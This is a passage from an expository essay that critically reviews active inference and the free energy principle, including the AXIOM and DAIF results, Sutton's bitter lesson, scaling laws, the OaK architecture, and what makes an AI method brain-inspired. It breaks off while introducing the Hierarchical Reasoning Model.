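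Suppose the person has not yet looked at the grass and can either open the door or look through the window. Opening the door shows the grass but lets in the cold. Looking through the window keeps the room warm but shows only a covered patio, which is always dry. The person doesn't care whether the ground is wet. Seeing the grass would reduce uncertainty about the rain by 0.23 nats on average, and seeing the patio would not reduce it at all.

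| Preference for warmth, p*(warm) | G for the door | G for the window | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.23 = 0.57 | 0.60 | Door |
| 0.70 | 1.20 − 0.23 = 0.97 | 0.36 | Window |

A curious agent opens the door if its preference for warmth is mild, but keeps it closed if that preference is stronger. AIXI needs an added exploration step to guarantee that it gathers such information, whereas here curiosity is part of the score. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents this as its main difference from reinforcement learning, where designers often add exploration as a separate component or a second objective.

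Planning is the same kind of calculation as perception, but it minimises a different quantity. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that, when states and actions are discrete, active inference separately minimises variational free energy for perception and expected free energy (G) for choosing actions. The definition of G also replaces the model with the distribution of states the system occupies in the long run. Friston's account is therefore less unified than the phrase "one quantity" suggests, although both quantities come from the same mathematics.

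### Predictive coding in the cortex

The principle doesn't specify how neurons would lower free energy. The best-known proposal is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard developed as a model of the visual cortex in 1999. In their model, higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones. The lower areas compare the predictions with their input and send back only the errors. Each area adjusts its estimate until the errors are as small as possible.

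If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, free energy becomes a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by its precision, which is a measure of how reliable that source is. An area then changes its estimate m at the rate

precision of input × (input − m) + precision of prediction × (prediction − m)

If the prediction is 20 and the input is 26, with equal precision, the estimate settles at 23. If the input is four times as precise as the prediction, it settles at 24.8. Neurons could compute this estimate with local signals, which is much of the proposal's appeal.

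Rao and Ballard trained their network on natural images. Its error units responded strongly to a short bar and weakly to a longer one, as some cells in the visual cortex do. Edges in natural scenes usually continue, so the network had learned to predict the longer bar at a higher level, which left little error. Brain recordings also show a larger response to an unexpected tone after a series of identical ones. But neurons that respond less to repeated input could produce part of this effect without predicting anything.

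Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Active Inference*, write that active inference has "substantial empirical support" in cognitive neuroscience, citing a 2024 review by Hodson and colleagues. That review is more cautious. It finds modest support for predictive coding, and notes that models without any downward predictions can explain some of the positive results. Most of the active inference studies it covers fitted a model to people's choices without comparing it with rivals such as reinforcement learning, so a good fit is weak evidence. Disproving predictive coding would not refute the free energy principle, since neurons might lower free energy in some other way.

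### AXIOM

The most prominent attempt to build competitive AI from the theory is *AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at several universities and the company VERSES, where Friston was chief science officer. AXIOM learns simple arcade-style games from the pixels on the screen. It uses neither neural networks nor gradient descent. Its world model has four parts, each of which sorts its data into clusters:

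- The slot model assigns every pixel to one of up to 32 objects, each with a position, colour and size.
- The identity model groups objects of similar colour and shape into types, so what AXIOM learns about one falling rock applies to all of them.
- The transition model stores simple patterns of motion, such as a ball in free flight.
- The recurrent model predicts each object's next motion, and the reward, from its type and position, the nearest other object and the player's action.

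AXIOM updates its beliefs and its model after every frame by lowering variational free energy. If no existing cluster explains a new observation well enough, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames, it tries merging pairs of clusters in the recurrent model and keeps a merge if the simpler model explains sampled data at least as well. To plan, it simulates up to 512 action sequences, each 32 steps long, and takes the first action of the best one.

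The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems known for learning quickly, BBF, which has no world model, and DreamerV3, which has one. Each system played ten new games for 10,000 steps, with ten runs per game. The scores are average total rewards:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
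| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

AXIOM has the highest average reward in six games, by a wide margin in Gold and Hunt, and ties with one of the two baselines, BBF and DreamerV3, in two others. *AXIOM* describes its reward as higher or on par in every game, but both baselines did better in Cross and Drive. VERSES AI gives AXIOM a normalised score of 0.77 and DreamerV3 0.48. AXIOM has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF and 221 for DreamerV3.

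AXIOM's advantage is mainly that it learns faster. When the researchers gave the baselines 100,000 steps in Hunt, BBF reached about the score AXIOM had reached in 10,000, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both baselines improved but stayed below AXIOM.

The parts of this that follow from the principle are the rules for updating beliefs and the preference for a simpler model that explains the data equally well. Without the mergers, AXIOM's score fell from 206 to 48 in Hunt and from 190 to 45 in Gold. But other Bayesian methods also penalise complexity, so even this success isn't specific to Friston's theory.

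The assumptions about objects do not follow from the free energy principle. The designers decided that a scene consists of separate objects, that objects move in simple patterns, and that each one interacts mainly with its nearest neighbour. They also designed the games, which contain single-coloured shapes that move and interact in these ways, so the assumptions are a strong inductive bias that matches the task. *AXIOM* acknowledges that people engineered these assumptions and the system did not discover them. The comparison had no baseline with the same assumptions and a different objective, so it can't separate the contribution of the free energy objective from that of the assumptions.

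The planning results fit the theory less well. AXIOM's planner adds a tenth of the information gain to the predicted rewards, which come from the game. The designers chose that weight, whereas the equation for expected free energy gives information gain full weight. Even at a tenth, removing information gain raised the score in eight of the ten games. Collisions are informative at first, so a curious agent repeats them and loses points. But the higher scores don't always mean better play. In Cross, where the player must cross a busy road, the agent without information gain stopped trying to cross after a few accidents. The researchers expect curiosity to matter more in games that are harder to explore.

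### Robots and results at larger scale

Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), also from VERSES, applied active inference to the Habitat Benchmark in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*. In the benchmark, a simulated robot tidies a house, moves groceries and sets a table. The robot's controller predicts the arm's position at the goal and moves the joints to reduce the error in that prediction. If the arm cannot reach, the controller drives the wheels to reduce the remaining error.

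The system succeeded in 66.5% of attempts, compared with 54.7% for the best baseline, which chained together skills learned by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from setting the table (50% against 29%), while tidying the house barely improved (72.5% against 71%). The baseline needed 100 million training steps for each of seven skills, whereas Pezzato and colleagues tuned each skill by hand over a few episodes. Their robot also had a floor map, used a standard route-finding algorithm, and received the state of drawers and fridge doors directly. The controller is a success for active inference, but people supplied much of what a general learner would have to work out for itself.

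Both 2025 systems came from VERSES AI, which announced in June 2026 that it was ending its AI research and development and that Friston had resigned (VERSES AI, 2026). The company cited limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time needed to earn revenue. Its decision ended the main commercial effort to scale up these methods, but a failure to raise money does not test the theory.

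Akgül and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark ran the broadest test from 2026. They write that active inference "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL", and that earlier attempts largely rediscovered known methods of exploration. Their system, DAIF, adds an idea from active inference to a kind of reinforcement learning that predicts the whole range of possible future rewards instead of just the average. DAIF compresses situations into a simpler internal representation and learns the range of rewards from that, without needing a separate model of how the world changes.

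DAIF was tested on 19 control tasks, some with soft-bodied robots and some from raw pixels. One comparison system, DTD3, was identical to DAIF but without the active inference component. AXIOM's tests had no comparison of this kind. On the seven soft-robot tasks, DAIF's average rank for learning speed was 1.5 out of four systems, and DTD3's was 2.0. In a small grid world where a simpler hidden structure controlled the reward, DAIF kept finding the reward as the problem grew, while the other methods failed. Without that structure, DAIF did no better than ordinary distributional learning.

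This is better evidence that the theory can contribute something useful, but DAIF is a neural network that maximises a reward its designers supply. In Akgül and colleagues' derivation, the agent's preferred observations serve as the reward function, and the rest of the objective reduces to learning a world model and keeping actions varied. In practice, they left out the term for varied actions because adding random noise to the actions worked better.

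*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) is more ambitious. It proposes that a robot should act from habit until its predictions fail, then reason about the error and add what it learns to its habits. Such an agent would improve through its own experience rather than mainly through more parameters and training data, as LLMs do. The working systems above all handle a far narrower range of tasks than LLMs.

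### Does the principle predict anything?

A well-known puzzle is why an organism that minimises surprise doesn't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and his colleagues reply that a human's model predicts food, warmth and company, so a lifetime in a dark room would be very surprising. Expected free energy also includes information gain, which gives the organism a second reason to leave. The problem can arise in practice when this term is missing, as it did for the agent in Cross that stopped crossing the road.

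The reply works, but a more serious objection is that the principle fits any behaviour and so predicts none. A theorist can set the preference for warmth at 0.55 if a person opens the door to look at the grass, or at 0.70 if the person stays inside, and either action then minimises expected free energy. The reward hypothesis has the same weakness when someone chooses the reward after seeing the behaviour. Active inference also separates belief from desire less clearly than the reward hypothesis does because, as *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains, it merges what the agent expects and what it wants into one function.

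Friston accepts that the free energy principle can't be falsified. He compares it to the principle of least action, which physicists use to derive equations of motion for particular systems. On this view, scientists ask whether a given system conforms to the principle, and they test specific models, such as predictive coding, that add claims about how the brain conforms to it.

The philosopher Mel Andrews similarly treats the principle as a mathematical structure that scientists can interpret in different ways, and argues that it is a category mistake to demand that the structure itself be falsifiable. Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright are more critical, and observe that the principle's supporters have called it a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative, which are very different claims.

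Specific models can make risky predictions. A researcher could first measure how much a person prefers warmth when there is nothing to learn. The model of the door and the window then has no free parameters, and it predicts that the person will open the door only if the preference is below about 0.56. A pure reward-seeking model predicts that the person will never open it if knowing about the rain brings no later benefit.

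Friston's answer is therefore coherent, but it limits what the principle can explain. If a failed model never counts against the principle, a successful one can't count much in its favour. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* makes a similar argument from the mathematics, that variational free energy only measures how far apart two functions are, so the biological content of the theory "must come from somewhere else".

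### Markov blankets

To apply the principle, a theorist has to define the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Friston uses a Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of probabilities. A blanket is a set of variables between the inside and the outside. Once their state is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. Friston divides an organism's blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. He argues that the inside of such a system will look as if it were making inferences about the outside.

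Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that this turns a feature of a model into a feature of the world. Suppose rain wets the grass and the grass wets a person's shoes. Anyone who knows the grass is wet learns nothing more about the rain from the shoes. The grass is therefore a Markov blanket between the shoes and the rain, but it isn't a sense organ, and the shoes don't infer anything. The blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller adds a puddle that comes from the rain and also wets the shoes, the grass alone is no longer a blanket.

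Bruineberg and colleagues suggest separate names for two uses of the term "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for calculating with a model, and a "Friston blanket" is a supposed physical boundary between an agent and its environment. The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist, so a philosopher who uses blankets to show where a mind ends needs a separate argument.

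Defenders reply in two ways. One reply is that Friston's blankets apply to how a physical system changes over time, not to any diagram someone draws. A cell membrane limits how the inside and outside affect each other, and shoes do not maintain a boundary by acting. This makes blankets a matter of fact, but researchers must then show, case by case, that real organisms have the right dynamics. The other reply is that the principle claims only that such systems behave as if they were inferring. Defenders who say this don't need that evidence, but they give up the claim that brains literally represent the world and lower free energy.

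## General methods that improve with computing power

AIXI and the free energy principle specify what an agent optimises, while Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is about which methods to use, whatever the objective. It argues that general methods such as search and learning eventually outperform methods that rely on researchers' knowledge, for three reasons. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so engineers gain vastly more of it over slightly more than the length of a research project. Search and learning can use almost any amount of it. Knowledge that researchers build into a system helps in the short term, but progress then levels off.

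The third premise is partly about how researchers behave. Sutton writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice, researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, people grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. This generalisation from history is only as reliable as the cases it is based on.

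### Chess, Go, speech and vision

AI systems use more computing power both because it has become cheaper and because developers spend more on it. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, spending would grow more than 6,000-fold in ten years. Growth in spending has therefore contributed more than falling prices, and it depends on investors who could stop funding it.

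Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. But it also contained a great deal of human knowledge, including an evaluation function with about 8,000 features and an opening book that grandmasters helped to prepare (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002, *Deep Blue*). The match is therefore good evidence that search can make use of more computing power, but weaker evidence that it can do without human knowledge.

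Go provides a cleaner test. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained two networks of the same design, one to imitate expert moves and the other by playing against itself. The first network was stronger initially and always predicted human moves better, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught program, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This is the pattern Sutton describes, but Go suits it well because the program had the exact rules and could simulate games perfectly, and because even random play produces a winner to learn from.

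In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce certain sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical approach came to dominate the field, and deep learning later used even less built-in knowledge, with more computation and huge training sets. But people had to transcribe much of that training data. The case shows that learning beat hand-written rules, but not how much of the improvement came from computation and how much from human input.

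In computer vision, researchers once programmed systems to look for edges, simple solids or hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. Networks that learned their own features replaced these methods, but the successful ones kept convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. Sutton acknowledges this, although in the same essay he advises against building in simple ideas about space or symmetry. Within a week, the roboticist Brooks (2019) objected in *A Better Lesson* that people design convolution, and that making a network learn it from scratch would greatly increase the computation needed for training.

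Later experiments tested whether convolution limits accuracy as training scales up. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer with few assumptions about images. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images but better after training on 300 million, which fits the bitter lesson. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then trained convolutional networks on 4 billion images with computing budgets similar to those of transformers, and the two designs reached similar accuracy.

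The third premise therefore needs a qualification, because some built-in knowledge can help early and still scale well. A hand-designed edge detector limits what the rest of the system can learn from, whereas convolution lets the network learn its own features and only requires it to reuse them across the image.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how fast one measured quantity improves as computing power grows:

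L(C) = L∞ + a × C^−b

L is the loss on new text, and C is the computing power used in training. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large C became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the reducible loss. Researchers fit a and b to the results of many training runs.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that reducible loss was proportional to compute^−b, with b about 0.05 when they chose the model size well for each compute budget. At that rate, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times the compute.

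Small cuts in loss add up over a long text. If the reducible loss is 0.5 nats per token, an 11% cut lowers it by 0.054 nats. Over 100 tokens this comes to 5.4 nats, so the model assigns the actual passage about 230 times as much probability as before.

A general method can still scale badly, depending on its architecture. Kaplan and colleagues found that the LSTM, an older design, predicted the early tokens of a text as well as a transformer did, but fell behind on later ones because it made poorer use of the preceding text.

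Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The compute needed is roughly proportional to N × D. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also did better on most practical tests. The exact constants are less certain than they look in the formula, because Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the data in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got noticeably different ones.

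The formula also shows that when text runs out and D is fixed, a larger model shrinks only the middle term. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, using 200 million tokens. Repeating the data and enlarging the model eventually made results worse, but a much stronger penalty on large weights prevented that. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks helped further. They estimated that combining these methods could reach a given loss with about a fifth of the data. Computation can therefore replace some human text, at least at this small scale.

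Reinforcement learning follows a different curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate R on held-out problems as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the possible gain has arrived, and B controls how steep the rise is. Two invented methods show why the ceiling matters. Both start at 0.20 with B = 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches halfway at 1,000 GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for an hour is one GPU-hour). The slow one has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches halfway at 10,000.

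| Compute (GPU-hours) | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports cases where a researcher with a small budget would choose the wrong method, because the method that performs better with little compute performs worse with more. The paper presents these cases as an instance of the bitter lesson. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the early stages closely matched the final performance. The held-out problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so this result doesn't show that such curves can forecast new abilities.

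*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a power law to the loss of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, then uses it to predict the learning efficiency of a 72-billion-parameter model. Larger models learned more from the same amount of compute, which suggests that pretraining a larger model also makes later reinforcement learning more efficient.

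A trained model can also use more computation to answer each question, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of real software faults a model fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Tests could identify the working fixes, but on problems with no automatic check, choosing the most common answer stopped helping after a few hundred attempts. Reasoning for longer can also reduce accuracy, as it did on tasks built for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025).

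These curves don't explain which abilities appear. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row. As accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. Average loss doesn't give the accuracy on each step, so a forecaster has to measure that accuracy separately for every task.

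The value of the exponent also needs an explanation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. If the usefulness of the kth skill is proportional to k^−(1+α), the loss remaining after n skills falls roughly as n^−α. The exponent would then come from the data, and the smooth curve would be the sum of many abrupt gains. This is one of several competing explanations. If it is right, a single scaling law can describe a network with thousands of distinct learned mechanisms, so the law doesn't favour the single-framework view at that level.

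### Sutton's case against LLMs

Many AI developers regard LLMs as the clearest confirmation of the bitter lesson, since a simple objective and ever more computation outperformed decades of hand-built language rules. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, an investment firm he had approached about funding, Sutton called LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on what people have written, and the internet is finite. He praised them as a breakthrough in language and put their share of intelligence at "20 percent or a quarter". He gave no way of calculating that share, so it is his impression of how much is missing rather than a measurement.

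His colleague Khurram Javed extends the objection to synthetic data, which computers generate for training. Someone has to decide which artificial data is useful, and Javed thinks this keeps human expertise as the bottleneck. For example, experts would have to design suitable data before a drone could learn to navigate by echoes. When the interviewer said that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to repair the simulator whenever it departed from reality, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator. Javed fairly describes how much human work such projects need, but his argument is weaker when applied to the future, because AI agents could take over some of the engineering.

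Sutton thinks generative AI can make true discoveries only if it has a way of checking its results, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. In his view, discovery requires a system to generate variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. Ordinary generative models produce variations but cannot reliably identify the good ones. He counts AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and Claude Code, a programming agent built on an LLM, as capable of true discovery because they can check their results.

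This is a large concession, because developers already train LLMs by reinforcement learning on programs and proofs that a computer can check. The complaint is strongest in fields where success is slow or hard to measure.

Sutton's remaining objection is that an LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. He and Javed base this objection on the "big world" hypothesis that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. The world contains other agents, and two equally complex agents cannot fully model each other. Every agent must therefore rely on approximations and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

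Suppose a predictor can store only one number and must forecast the temperature in a place where every winter day is 0°C and every summer day is 20°C. The best fixed guess is 10°C, which gives a squared error of 100 every day. A predictor that moves its guess halfway to each day's temperature is off by 20 degrees on the first day of a season, then 10, then 5, and its average squared error over a 180-day season is about 3. With more memory, it could store both temperatures and the calendar. The hypothesis is that no real agent ever has enough memory for everything that matters.

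This is a good argument for continual adaptation, but it doesn't show that the weights have to change. A fixed network that receives the past week's temperatures as part of its input can also adjust its guess. Javed accepts that context changes what a model does, but thinks it isn't enough for some kinds of learning. For example, people who lose their sense of body position cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

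### The OaK architecture

OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that learns in this way. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches a door. Knowledge is what the agent has learned about the results of following its options. The agent has a single overall reward, but it also sets itself smaller problems. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in 2025, describes a five-step progression:

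1. The agent constructs new features, which are signals that describe its situation.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of reaching a situation where a particular feature is strong.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option ends and how much reward it collects on the way.
5. It uses these models to plan.

galtay, a blogger who summarised another of Sutton's 2025 talks, adds that all of this should run in parallel. The agent ranks its features, creates subproblems only for the best ones, and tracks how useful everything has been. Planning with options lets it think in long strides, such as "fly to another city", without simulating every movement. New features build on earlier ones, so its concepts can become more abstract. Each weight also has its own step size, which the agent learns, so that new experience can change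 some weights quickly and leave others almost untouched.

The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton, speaking at MIT, compared self-set subproblems to a baby playing with one toy after another. He called the idea an insight into what "our mental life is like". This is in tension with his 2019 warning against building in how we think we think. He would reply that OaK contains a method for finding concepts but no concepts about any particular world. Subproblems, options and planning are still a specific theory of how minds work, though, and only experiments can show whether it scales better than a less structured learner.

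The main published demonstration is small. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the steps from subproblem to planning in grids of two and four rooms. Reaching the goal earned +1, and each step through a penalty area cost 1. For each feature x, the agent looked for an option with the highest expected value of

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ^(K−1) × R_K + γ^(K−1) × [v(s) + b × x(s)]

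R₁ to R_K are the ordinary rewards until the option stops in state s at step K. The discount γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The agent currently estimates the value of state s as v(s), and b is a bonus for stopping where the feature is strong.

Suppose the feature marks a doorway and v is still zero. The direct route takes 5 steps, three of them through the penalty area, and a detour takes 11. With b = 1, the direct route scores about −2.0 and the detour 0.9, so the agent learns the detour. With b = 100, the direct route scores 93.1 and the detour 90.4, so the agent learns the direct route because the bonus outweighs the penalties. The experiments showed the same change in behaviour.

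In the two-room grid, planning was much faster with the detour option than with single moves or the shortest path to the doorway. In the four-room grid, a third of moves went in an unintended direction by chance. Planning was again fastest with options that took account of reward, ahead of options produced in three other ways. Planning with single moves eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value, but Sutton and colleagues think this difference may mean little.

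The researchers themselves chose the doorways as features, ran the steps one after another and used no deep network. The experiment didn't test whether an agent can invent useful features, the ability that would make OaK open-ended. At MIT, Sutton said he could not show large-scale examples because the design needs reliable continual learning, which the field doesn't have yet. He sees promise in techniques such as continual backpropagation, which keeps adding new random units to a network.

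Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models whose abstractions the system discovers for itself. AXIOM is a counterexample to Sutton's original claim because it learned the dynamics of small games and simulated action sequences before moving. But its designers supplied the idea of separate objects, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim.

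In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* describes the lab's first research result, an algorithm called NetworkIDBD. Ordinary gradient descent attributes an error to all of a network's weights, so the network partly learns noise. NetworkIDBD learns which signals help with prediction and gives them more of the credit. In the lab's own tests, it found the real pattern in a noisy stream where ordinary gradient descent failed. The result is relevant to the step sizes in OaK, but not to its features, options or planning.

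Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that, with current technology, just keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects hardware to become 100 times more efficient in ten years, so the goal would be within reach by then if such an agent could run on 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already use less power than that, but the lab has not demonstrated it.

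### Imitation as a starting point

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, later replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary, and that a model of what people write is a useful starting point for learning how the world works.

The advantage is easy to see when rewards are rare. Suppose a correct answer consists of 20 specific tokens, and a network picks each token at random from 50,000 options. Its chance of success is about 1 in 10^94, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model might succeed once in 50 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make success more likely, and training can move on to harder problems as the model improves.

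AlphaGo Zero ended up stronger without learning from human games, but a Go program gets a result after every game, even if it plays at random. A random string of characters almost never forms a useful program or a valid proof, so the case for starting with imitation is stronger in software and mathematics than in Go. The case is weaker for physical skills because, as Sutton points out, nobody can tell a learner exactly how to move each muscle.

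Oak Lab's position is compatible with much of Patel's argument. Javed told Sequoia Capital that any amount of pretraining is fine, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. But he thinks developers would have to train a new model with Oak Lab's algorithms from the start, because the network must learn how to learn while it acquires knowledge.

David Silver, Sutton's former student and a leader of the AlphaGo project, has taken a stricter position. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe his plan for a "superlearner" that gets all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pretraining. If it learned to write software or prove theorems that way, this would show that reinforcement learning doesn't need imitation, even if imitation is a shortcut.

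## What makes a method brain-inspired

Sutton's general methods don't come from neuroscience, but convolution, a built-in structure that scaled well, traces back to experiments on cats. On a strict definition, a method is brain-inspired only if a finding about brains suggested it and the borrowed feature improves the result. We can check the first condition in historical records, but checking the second requires an experiment that compares the method with and without the feature.

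This excludes much of what people call brain-inspired. Naming a component after a part of the brain doesn't change how it works, and a resemblance that researchers notice only after building a system can't have guided its design. Sharing a goal with the brain isn't enough either, because engineers can reach the same goal in a different way. AXIOM, for instance, lowers free energy, as Friston thinks brains do, but it does so with statistical clusters.

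### Four cases from the history of AI

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others responded to an edge at that angle anywhere in a small region. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1980 network, the neocognitron, which alternated layers of feature detectors with layers that tolerated small shifts. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a related design to read handwritten digits.

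Convolution therefore meets the first condition, and it meets the second at least when data are limited, since convolutional networks then outperform transformers on images. But engineers added exact weight sharing across positions, which the cortex can't do because a neuron has no way to copy the connection strengths of a distant one.

Experience replay is a borderline case of a brain-inspired method. DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program, stored a record of each screen, the action it took, the reward and the next screen, then trained on random samples of these records. Successive screens are nearly identical, so training only on the latest ones would fit the weights to whatever was happening at that moment. When DeepMind switched replay off in the 2015 version, the average score in Breakout fell from 317 to 10.

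DeepMind's Atari system used experience replay, which Long-Ji Lin introduced for reinforcement learning in 1992. Asterisk describes the system as partly a digital echo of the hippocampus, where cells that were active during an experience fire again in the same pattern during rest. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their influential recordings of this replay in sleeping rats in 1994. Neuroscience may therefore have encouraged DeepMind to use a method that already existed.

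With temporal-difference learning, the influence ran mainly from AI to neuroscience. Sutton's 1988 algorithm improves a prediction of future reward by comparing it with a slightly later prediction:

error = reward + γ × new prediction − old prediction

Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. At first the juice is unexpected and produces an error of 1. After learning, the light produces the error of 1, because it raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and the juice produces none. If the juice does not arrive, the error is −1. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys showed dopamine neurons responding in this pattern, and Read Montague, Peter Dayan and others recognised the match. The algorithm had already grown out of computer science and psychological theories of animal learning, so the dopamine findings could not have inspired it, but they are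 evidence that brains may use a similar rule.

The transformer fails the first condition more clearly. Researchers at Google designed it in 2017 for machine translation, and one of its main attractions was that it could process all the words of a training sentence in parallel. Its central operation is called "attention", a term from psychology, but it is a weighted average of information from different tokens.

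### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) allows a closer test, because its designers stated which findings they borrowed and published the code. According to Fortune (2025), two undergraduates developed HRM in a brain laboratory at Tsinghua University, believing it could surpass transformers entirely. They later founded Sapient Intelligence, which released the model in June 2025.

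HRM became known for its results on ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle has two or three pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every input might have one blue cell and several red ones, and every output might keep only the red cells in the blue cell's row. The solver then gets a new input and two attempts to produce the output with every cell correct. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context.

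Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from three observations about the brain. The cortex is organised as a hierarchy, its higher areas work on slower timescales than its lower ones, and feedback connections let it refine its representations repeatedly. HRM accordingly has a fast module f_L and a slow module f_H, each with its own state:

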